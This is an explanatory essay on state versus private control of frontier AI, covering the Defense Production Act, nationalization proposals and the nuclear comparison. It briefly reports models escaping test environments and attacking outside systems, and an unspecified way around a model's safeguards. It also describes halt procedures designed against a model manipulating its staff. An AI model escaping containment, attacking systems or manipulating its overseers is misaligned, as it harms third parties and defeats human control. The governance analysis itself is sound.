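# Should Governments or Private Companies Control Frontier AI, and Do Risk Warnings Affect the Choice?

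## Who builds frontier AI, and what it means to control it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do nearly all of that work. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of new AI. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models in the United States. China, the only other country near the frontier, also relies on private and part-private firms, but its government has many more ways to direct them.

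For years, AI safety researchers, scenario writers and participants in classified policy discussions considered whether a government should take over this work. The question reached the wider public in early 2026, when the US Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over military use of the company's models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that dispute as the moment when the technical question of whether an AI system does what its makers intend became a question about sovereignty.

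Spending helps explain the companies' position. Segal puts US government spending on nondefense AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, and US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The ratio of about 33 to 1 is only a rough guide, since the figures cover different years, one counts research and the other investment, and the public figure excludes the military. Military spending could narrow the gap considerably. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That amount, which was a request and not an appropriation, is almost fourteen times the nondefense research figure for 2025.

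Public money drove earlier strategic technologies such as nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, so the state already had the scientists and the knowledge when it decided how to use those technologies. With AI, Segal observes, companies hold most of the knowledge about what new models can and cannot do. A government that wanted to run AI development would have to win over, hire or compel the people who do it now.

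### The parts of control

In this debate, control means the power to decide what a developer builds, who runs the work, who may use the result and when it is released. People often equate control with ownership, and so with "nationalization", in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. The Cairo Review considers that word misleading because the real dispute is over custody of the models, access to them and the final say over their release, much of which a government can gain without buying or seizing anything.

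Ownership brings a claim on profits and, with enough shares, the right to choose directors. Political pressure can sometimes also influence who runs a company. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how Jensen Huang resigned that month as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. The board announced that it did not intend to bring him back. President Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated him within a week.

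The US government has stayed out of the daily operation of frontier AI, which includes hiring researchers, choosing what to train and assigning chips. In 2026 it acted as an evaluator, an early customer and a coordinator of cyber defense.

Release authority, the power to decide whether a finished model is released and to whom, caused far more trouble. Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected companies and organizations. Later in 2026, the company released Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos 5 model. The US government had access to it restricted for a time because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. They published no evidence, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Amazon's cloud business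 had reportedly raised the alarm, which brought a third party into the decision. The Cairo Review concludes that nobody had settled who had final authority.

A state may also want access to a model without wanting to decide who else gets it. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for companies to give federal agencies access to new models for 30 days before release. Security is a separate concern. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that companies may be unable to protect weights from well-resourced states without government help. This gives even firm supporters of private ownership a reason to accept government involvement in security.

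The remaining part is liability, or who pays when a model does harm. A private developer can face a lawsuit. If a government took over the developer, liability would have to be settled again, and it would be even less clear if the government directed the company's work without owning it.

### The arrangements, from least to most state power

These parts can combine in many ways. The order below is rough, since a small shareholding may give a government less say than a strict license would.

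1. Ordinary law: companies build and release what they choose, and courts and regulators deal with harm under general rules.
2. Reporting duties: developers must tell the government about large training runs, test results or accidents, but need no permission to go ahead.
3. Licensing: a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases certain models, and the government can refuse.
4. Defense contracts: the government buys models for military and intelligence work, and bargains as a customer over terms, security and priority.
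5. Equity stakes: the state becomes a shareholder, as the US government did in the chipmaker Intel.
6. A state-run project: the government gathers the most advanced work into one program under its own direction, perhaps with the companies as contractors.
7. Seizure: the state takes a company or its assets whether or not the owners agree.

In late 2026 the United States had parts of several of these forms of control. Its agencies held contracts with AI companies and tested models that the companies submitted voluntarily. The June order avoided any licensing scheme, and Trump had shown interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to widen the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits where AI systems help build their successors. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted the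 government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that risk catastrophe. Analysts call this kind of growing state control without a change of owner "soft nationalization".

### What the Defense Production Act permits

Most discussions of how the United States could compel an AI company focus on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and modelled it on the emergency statutes of the Second World War. Three of its seven original titles remain, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what they do. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize government contracts when national defense calls for it. Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers, including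 the power to arrange voluntary agreements with industry.

"National defense" has a broad meaning under the Act. Presidents have used the law for vaccines, baby formula and California's electricity supply. In October 2026, Trump invoked it to open federal funding to oil production and refining (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

The government has already used the Act on AI once, in a mild form. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act's Title VII power to gather information. It required developers to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It did not specify which tests to run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

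Title I is much stronger, but its reach is disputed. The fullest treatment is *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which the law professor wrote after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to override Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein separates two powers. The first lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' when it buys a product the company already sells. Agencies routinely use this power for both software and hardware, and nobody seriously contests it. The second lets the president require a company to accept new contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Read literally, that covers almost anything, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define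 its limits.

For an AI company, the dispute depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. If the government demands a model without its contractual usage rules, government lawyers can argue that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale differ. The company can reply that the rules are part of the service and that it sells the unrestricted version to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause somewhat favors the government in this case.

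A government order to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks looks much more like a demand for a new product. Some federal agencies hold that the Act can force a company to make things it does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly, and did not. Regulations under the Act also let a company turn down an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining also raises a free speech problem, because it would be compelled speech if training a model counts as a form of expression. The courts have not decided whether it does.

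Past use of the Act gives the companies some support. Joel Dodge, a specialist on the Act at Vanderbilt University, says in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government has used it to make a company produce something the company considers unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. But a threat to use the Act may work without going to court, because refusing an order can bring criminal penalties, and a company that sees a real chance of losing may prefer to settle.

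A more radical use would target the companies' chips rather than their products. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the allocation power, read literally, might let a president direct so much computing hardware to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The state would then have a monopoly in practice, even though the companies' ownership would not change. It is doubtful that courts or Congress would allow this.

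The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August 2026 draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and the president signed the resulting stopgap funding law on September 2. A longer renewal pending in the House would run to 2031 and confine the Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also limit share purchases under the Act. The House Financial Services Committee approved that bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, so support for limiting these powers comes from both parties.

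### Why seizure would cost money

None of the surviving titles gives the president a general power to take a company. Title II of the original Act came closer by allowing the government to requisition materials and property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). A president who announced a seizure without authority from Congress would also have a precedent against him or her. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without such authority.

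Congress could authorize nationalization, but the government would have to pay the owners. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", which courts normally measure by fair market value.

The price of a government takeover would be hard to set because much of what investors pay for in an AI company is hope about systems that do not exist yet. Google's AI work has no share price of its own and is intertwined with the rest of a company worth well over a trillion dollars. Lesser forms of control mostly avoid the need for compensation. Reporting rules do not ordinarily count as a taking, and the government pays for what it orders under the Defense Production Act. But if the government directed a private company heavily enough, that might amount to a taking even without a change of ownership, and the owners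 could sue on that ground.

### Risk warnings and the questions inside them

A risk warning is a public statement or disclosure that AI may cause grave harm. The most familiar kind is the expert statement, and some experts have warned that very powerful AI could cause human extinction. Companies also issue warnings about their own products. Anthropic did so when it explained why it was withholding Mythos, and again in June 2026 when it wrote that AI models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. Other warnings come from employees who resign and give their reasons, and from incident reports, which describe something that has already gone wrong. Public bodies issue official assessments, and may have run their own tests or hold secret intelligence.

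Risk warnings do not all carry the same weight. An incident report describes an event that outsiders can sometimes verify, whereas an expert's statement about extinction is a forecast. A company knows its model better than anyone, but it also sells the model, so its claim that the model is dangerously powerful can also serve as advertising. Someone who resigns gives up a salary to speak, which is some evidence that they are sincere but not that they are right. An official warning may rest on facts that no one outside government can examine, as the Fable 5 restriction did.

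Warnings about frontier AI tend to mix three questions: whether anyone should build it, how carefully, and who should do it. Answering one does not settle the others. Three people could believe the same warning that a new model can find software flaws on a large scale, and still disagree about whether such models should not exist, need more testing, or should be held only by a government. The Cairo Review finds a similar mix in Anthropic's public case, which combines the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States and its companies should stay well ahead of China. The first claim is about how carefully to build AI and the second is about who should build it, and they can conflict because a country trying to keep its lead has a reason to hurry.

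People who agree that the state should build frontier AI can still disagree about how fast to build it and with what safeguards. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hastings-Woodhouse also starts from a project under direct US government control. Her design lets technical staff trigger an emergency pause, requires a safety case before each new stage of development, and keeps open the option of abandoning the attempt to build AGI quickly if the evidence shows that nobody can do it safely.

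## The case for state control

Some sympathy for a government project comes from inside the industry. Around the start of March 2026, while OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions from the public on X. Futurism quotes him as writing that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that in the same session he called the government's dispute with Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", so he was not inviting a takeover.

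Others argue for outright state control on four grounds: the security of the models, the number of people who hold them, the legitimacy of private ownership, and the public's claim to models that its writing helped create. Someone who accepts one of these arguments may well reject the institution that another supports.

### Keeping the models from foreign states

The current security argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript published in June 2024, he predicted that AI would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task by about 2030, and that this superintelligence would decide military competition between states.

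Aschenbrenner's chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, starts from the fact that a finished model is a file, so a thief who copies it gets what the developer spent years and billions of dollars to make. In the short run, he worried even more about what he called algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training work, because a researcher can carry them out of the building in their head. He guessed that keeping those methods secret could be worth as much to the United States as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. The case that troubled him most was the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. China could set such a model to work at once and erase the American lead, forcing both countries to hurry. A country whose lead shrinks from a year or two to a month or two, he argued, can no longer stop to check whether its systems are safe.

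Aschenbrenner doubted that a company could protect a model's weights by itself. He thought Google DeepMind probably had the best security of any developer, yet he said it rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would bring the odds below 10 percent. The measures Aschenbrenner proposes include data centers that are disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers working in rooms built for handling state secrets, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. Governments can also vet employees far more intrusively than companies can, and can threaten leakers with prison.

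Companies have a commercial reason to do less than this. If security measures slow research by 10 percent, a company that adopts them alone falls behind its competitors. The country would still be better off if every company adopted them, because keeping a lead while working at 90 percent speed is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen.

Later writers mostly agree that the models are vulnerable to theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further than Aschenbrenner and says China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer already. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most developers at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would stop a determined major power. But the same assessment weakens the argument for a takeover. It recommends a partnership between government and companies, which would leave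 ownership unchanged. It also estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development, so a state project that began in 2027 might not have the security that justified it until 2032, two years after Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* adds that security of this kind would greatly slow all work, including safety research.

Governments also lose secrets. Aschenbrenner's own list of thefts by foreign spies includes 22 million security clearance files taken from the US government. His evidence is a good reason for intelligence agencies to help guard the models, but a weaker reason for the government to own them, because a company can accept guards, vetting and inspections under a contract.

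### Fewer holders, fewer chances of disaster

A separate argument is that proliferation, the spread of a dangerous technology to more holders, raises the chance that someone will use a powerful system for an attack or release one that people cannot control.

If each holder of frontier AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 3 percent with three holders (1 − 0.99³) and about 26 percent with thirty (1 − 0.99³⁰). The 1 percent is invented, but for any small risk per holder, the total risk rises steeply with the number of holders.

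The calculation assumes that the risk per holder stays the same as the number of holders falls, which may not be true. Governments are often more patient than companies under commercial pressure, which would lower the risk. But a government that is the sole holder might use the technology against its own citizens or frighten other states into starting crash programs, and either would raise the risk. For this reason, people who take proliferation seriously are often undecided about whether a state takeover would be good on balance.

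The argument also requires a government to stop others, at home and abroad, from building the same thing, because a state laboratory alone would not keep the number of holders down. In *The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on a state program, Aschenbrenner accepts this and gives the United States the task of creating a nonproliferation regime and enforcing it if necessary. In earlier efforts of this kind, the United States and its partners slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and the spread of missile technology somewhat, but they failed to contain strong encryption, which is software, as an AI model is.

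### A weapon no company may own

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues that if AI developers are right about what they are building, the state should own and control it as it does nuclear weapons. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* (August 2026), he points out that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon, and that civilian nuclear work takes place under international inspection. Drug makers must complete years of trials, however strong the competition. One AI developer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has written that the most powerful AI systems may soon be more like weaponizable nuclear material than like airplanes or cars.

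Daalder could point to recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within two weeks of each other that their models had escaped from test environments and attacked outside companies' systems. He exaggerates when he writes that society asks nothing of these developers, since the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for a time that year. But no general rule requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before building it, which is his concern.

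He admits that his remedy is odd. He would like Anthropic's owners to sell the company to the European Union, not the US government, because he thinks the EU has shown a real commitment to regulation and safety. But if Anthropic has something comparable to a nuclear weapon, as his argument assumes, Washington would be unlikely to let a foreign power buy it.

Aschenbrenner makes the legitimacy argument for the American state specifically. He writes that a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and would not need loyal employees because AI would have replaced most of them. Americans keep the military in check through a single chain of command, constrained by laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than by letting many companies have nuclear arsenals. He thinks those institutions have proved themselves over centuries,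 while the special governance structures of AI companies failed the first time anyone tested them.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman agrees that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the wrong hands, and he argues for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Some readers took this as a call for a bailout, so he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, in which the public has to prevail over a few very rich men, and he proposes using the Defense Production Act. However, the Act gives no general power of seizure, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

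Ackerman's best evidence is a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make harm below it legal. Still, it is fair to ask why a company should have so much say in setting that threshold.

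Ackerman also suspects that some predictions of extinction are meant to raise the companies' value before they sell shares, and he concedes that outsiders cannot tell whether the developers are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. If the warnings are mostly advertising, the comparison with a weapon of mass destruction fails. His remaining complaints, about the loss of office jobs and the owners' political power, might justify taxes or antitrust action as easily as seizure.

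### The public as owner

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, argues for partial public ownership of AI companies because of how they trained their models. Developers used books, journalism, computer code, images and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (June 2026), Sanders compared this material to oil. Norway and Alaska put oil wealth into public funds, and he wants the United States to do the same with AI wealth.

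His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on AI companies, payable in their own shares. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and would be due 90 days after the bill became law. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have to split off their AI work, so that the public received a share of that part only. A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety.

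The shares would carry votes, and Sanders also wants equal representation on each company's board. With half the votes, the public could block a decision but would need other votes to pass one. Sanders presents this veto partly as a safety measure that would let Americans slow AI down if they choose.

Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is just enough to pay roughly 340 million people a little over $1,000 each. Those payments would use up the entire dividend, so the health care, education and housing that the bill also promises would have to wait until the companies grew.

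This design creates a conflict of interest, because the commissioners would have to protect public safety and keep the fund solvent, while the fund's value would depend on the success of companies they might need to slow down. A government that sends out checks from AI profits also has a reason to keep those profits coming. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, warns of perverse incentives once the government has a say in company boardrooms, and notes that the $200 million threshold would probably cover many companies besides the leaders. *No One Can Control the Future*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that everyone who makes anything draws on earlier work, and that doing so creates neither a debt nor a right to veto what the maker does next. Sanders has an answer to part of this, since AI developers copied the actual works on an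 enormous scale. But it is not obvious why that would entitle the government to board seats, since the usual remedy for such a wrong would be payment to the writers and artists.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors. The general idea had wider support. President Trump had also proposed that the government take equity in AI companies, without explaining how much or how it would use the votes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested some form of public wealth fund.

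In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) doubt that frontier AI can ever make a steady profit, because a model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, and free competitors are close behind. They argue that the government should take over the companies and run them only if investors come to the same view and the companies fail. Their reason for a takeover is that so many people use the products.

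They would then split each company in two. The research side would work like a national laboratory, with congressional funding and oversight and civil service salaries. The computing side would work like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated prices. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories, though none of these countries took over a company the size of OpenAI.

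The condition has not been met for Anthropic. Day (2026) reports in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, a column hostile to the company, that Anthropic priced its first public sale of shares at $81.3 billion on November 18, 2026. A successful share sale does not prove that a business will make money, so Schneier and Nathan Sanders may still be right about the economics. But a government following their advice in late 2026 would have left Anthropic alone.

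### Institutions that do not fit together

Nobody could carry out all of these proposals at once. Aschenbrenner wants a defense project that hides its methods from everyone except a few hundred vetted researchers. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want a civilian agency whose models are open and transparent, and they would drop the pursuit of AGI, which they consider fanciful and antisocial. Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to hold shares in AI companies, and that fund depends on the companies continuing to compete and earn money.

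Neither civilian plan would do much to limit proliferation. If the public owns half of each of ten companies, ten companies still hold frontier models, and if an agency publishes its models, anyone with a suitable computer can have a copy.

More limited instruments would let a government take some parts of control without others. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal body that has run dams and power plants in the American South since the 1930s, as a model and describes proposals for similar public management of computing and electricity. Kim also mentions nonvoting public shares, which would bring in money but no say in company decisions, and "golden shares", which give a government a veto when public safety is at stake. A government that only wanted to stop a dangerous release would need little more than this veto. The US government already holds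 a golden share in the steelmaker US Steel.

### How a single state project could work

Aschenbrenner imagined an arrangement closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to a military takeover of the laboratories. It might be a joint venture in which the government, the AI developers and the large cloud computing companies pool their work. The companies would agree "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would supply trillions of dollars. The core team would move to a secure site. He wanted the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials because Congress had known nothing of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

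Money might be a greater obstacle than law. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, converts that to about $100 billion a year today. That is roughly what private investors put into American AI in 2024, and more than twice what the Trump administration requested for government AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027. A state project on that scale would therefore have to use the companies' data centers as well as its own. The president might try to use the Defense Production Act's disputed allocation power to secure the chips and deny them to competitors.

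Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project should happen, but asks what would make it less dangerous. Her answer, which draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, centers on a board that could forbid the project to train a larger model or to use a finished one for research. Congress would create the board by law and fill it with civilians who have the technical knowledge to judge catastrophic risk. Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only make recommendations. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them, with a limit on how many may belong to one party.

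The board would vote before training starts, after the main phase of training, before anyone inside the project uses the model, and before the model gains access to further systems or data. At each vote, the technical staff would have to show that going ahead was acceptably safe, and proceeding would require a supermajority of the board.

Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking a designated colleague to stop it. This role would rotate among staff, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from higher up. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same person, because the data center would have no outside connections and could not be shut down remotely.

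Several of her other safeguards separate people whose interests might distort each other's judgment. One team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not help decide how to respond. Auditors would check whether everyone was following the rules. The analysts who track China's progress would work apart from the researchers, because a research team that wants to go faster benefits if that progress is exaggerated. Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit how far AI may speed up the project's own research. She reasons that if automated researchers made the work 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

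Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, a US intelligence system for sending critical news to the White House. According to a declassified history, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year.

A single project has one real advantage over competing companies here, because it can set one threshold for stopping that no domestic competitor can profit by ignoring. But Hastings-Woodhouse also concludes that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Aschenbrenner's project is meant to build AGI fast. A government that had spent trillions to stay ahead of China would be under heavy pressure to overrule the board or appoint a more compliant one. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a state project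 would handle such decisions well, but he thinks startups would handle them worse.

He presented the project mainly as a prediction and expected it to start in 2027 or 2028. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the AGI forecast behind this prediction depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. By late 2026 the US government had not begun to merge the companies.

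### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nearly everyone who argues for state control compares AI to nuclear weapons. The comparison helps explain how a state can depend on private companies without giving them the final product. American firms have long made parts for nuclear weapons, but none may possess a complete one. Aschenbrenner notes that his own project would be unusually private by that standard.

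History also suggests that a state can control a technology's dangerous uses without ending its civilian ones. Private companies went on to operate nuclear power plants. Boeing built long-range bombers with the military and then used what it had learned for the 707 passenger jet. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same path once the most dangerous years are over.

Unlike the bomb, which had no customers before the government built it, frontier models already have a great many. A government that withdrew them from public use would be taking a working product from people and businesses who depend on it. Model weights are also easier to copy than warheads, and nobody can recall them once they are public. Those who fall behind may soon catch up. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected freely available models to trail the frontier by a couple of years. Schneier and Nathan Sanders put the gap in 2026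 at only a few months. If they are right, a government would have to keep building better models to maintain its monopoly, or suppress the open models too.

Inspection is also harder for AI. Nuclear inspectors can tell fuel from bomb material by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that an inspector who walks through a data center finds no physical trace of whether the machines have been running a permitted or a forbidden computation. She suggests that controls inside the chips might eventually distinguish the two, but they would take years to develop.

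Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, because a government can count them and restrict their export. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which step in building AGI a government could prevent a rival from copying. The software that turns a model into a useful agent would be hard to protect, since a few engineers at a startup can write it in months. That leaves getting advanced chips and assembling enough of them into a cluster that might cost around $100 billion. But the scarcity of chips matters most for training a new model. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips, so a rival that obtains the weights can skip the most expensive step.

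## The case for private control under law

Most opponents of state control accept that courts, fraud statutes and other general rules should apply to AI, but they reject state ownership and licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wrote in June 2026 that broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone are more sensible ways to deal with AI than public ownership. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* would let federal agencies use AI tools, but not develop them or own the companies that do.

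### Talent, capital and speed

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against nationalizing AI in March 2026, during the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to a summary of his column in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen holds that private companies built the strongest models and that governments have failed to run advanced software projects at scale, so nationalization would give competitors the lead. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, adds that private investors can change strategy much faster than the federal government can.

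*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that Congress might underfund an AI regulator, however well it designed the agency. Its example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress support the bureau's work, yet it runs on outdated computer systems and lacks the money to do its job properly. Dean Ball later became the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to the Hoover Institution.

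Ball also grants that the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States hired able experts despite government pay scales. A state project could also use private staff. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, is critical of proposals for public AI but notes that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation each have successful ways of funding national research facilities through contractors. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, rejects the Manhattan Project as a simple model for AI but still sees a use for the institutions that grew out of it.

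The competence argument is therefore stronger against a civil service laboratory, like the one Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose, than against Aschenbrenner's joint venture. The joint venture would employ many of the companies' current researchers, if they agreed to join.

### Experiments that nobody planned

Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and nobody knows beforehand which will work. If the government owned part of the AI industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support, which technical methods to pursue and which uses to allow. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, so a planner then would have had little reason to choose them.

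The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compares AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, and recalls later headlines about Yahoo winning the search wars and whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. Reason magazine uses the example of Facebook, whose dominance many people in the 2010s thought would last unless Washington intervened. The share of American teenagers using the site fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022. Turning Facebook into a regulated utility might have made its position permanent. The example is imperfect because Facebook's owner, Meta, also owns Instagram, and some of the teenagers who left may have moved there.

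Regulators can protect established companies without being corrupt. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to see the interests of the companies it relies on as the public's interest. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. A government that owned shares in three AI companies would have an even stronger motive to keep new competitors out of the market.

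James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, draws on older examples in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, published in The Hill. In 1903, Samuel Langley's federally funded flying machines fell into the Potomac, and nine days after his last failure the Wright brothers flew on a budget of about $2,000. Erwin also claims that the Defense Department delayed the internet by as much as 17 years by restricting access to its early network, ARPANET. But he counts from the start of work on ARPANET in 1966 to the adoption of a common language for computer networks in 1983, and the Defense Department had also funded the development of that language.

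The argument from discovery is strongest where failure does little harm. People stop using a bad search engine, for example, and nobody else suffers much. If Daalder is right to compare frontier AI with nuclear weapons, a failed experiment could kill people who never agreed to take part, and trial and error would be a poor way to learn. Ball shares much of Thierer's outlook but accepts this point. He thinks that if misuse could be catastrophic, a free society may restrain a technology whose powers have only just appeared.

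### The Atomic Energy Commission as a test

Erwin's main example is the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project at the end of 1946. Until 1954 the government had a legal monopoly on nuclear fuel and the plants that made or used it. Erwin argues that the commission put weapons before electricity, and that nuclear power could otherwise have brought the cost of electricity close to zero.

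*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) confirms that the Atomic Energy Commission put weapons first. The law made bomb production the commission's main job, and the commissioners put off large civilian projects until that work was secure. In 1947 they canceled the Daniels pile, an early attempt at a power reactor that had brought in engineers from Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers. Its designer, Farrington Daniels, recalled in an interview that the commission had decided the country needed "more bombs, not more kilowatts" (quoted in Atomic Insights, *Why did the US Atomic Energy Commission kill Daniels Pile in 1947?*).

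But some causes of the delay would also have affected a private industry. Uranium was scarce and reactor designs were secret. According to Energy from Thorium, a site run by advocates of another kind of reactor, the commission's chairman told President Truman in 1947 that the country had too few bombs to matter in a war. In 1950 Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb, which made power reactors an even lower priority. Mazuzan and Walker found that key officials at the commission believed private industry was best placed to develop power reactors, and the commission's own research eventually merged with industry's efforts.

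Companies still worked on the program under the monopoly. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, and the University of California operated Los Alamos. The commission kept these contractors because hiring their scientists directly would have caused long delays. The program was already weakened when the commission inherited it, because people had left while politicians argued for a year and a half over who should control it. A long fight over who should own AI companies could do similar damage, especially because their researchers can easily find other work.

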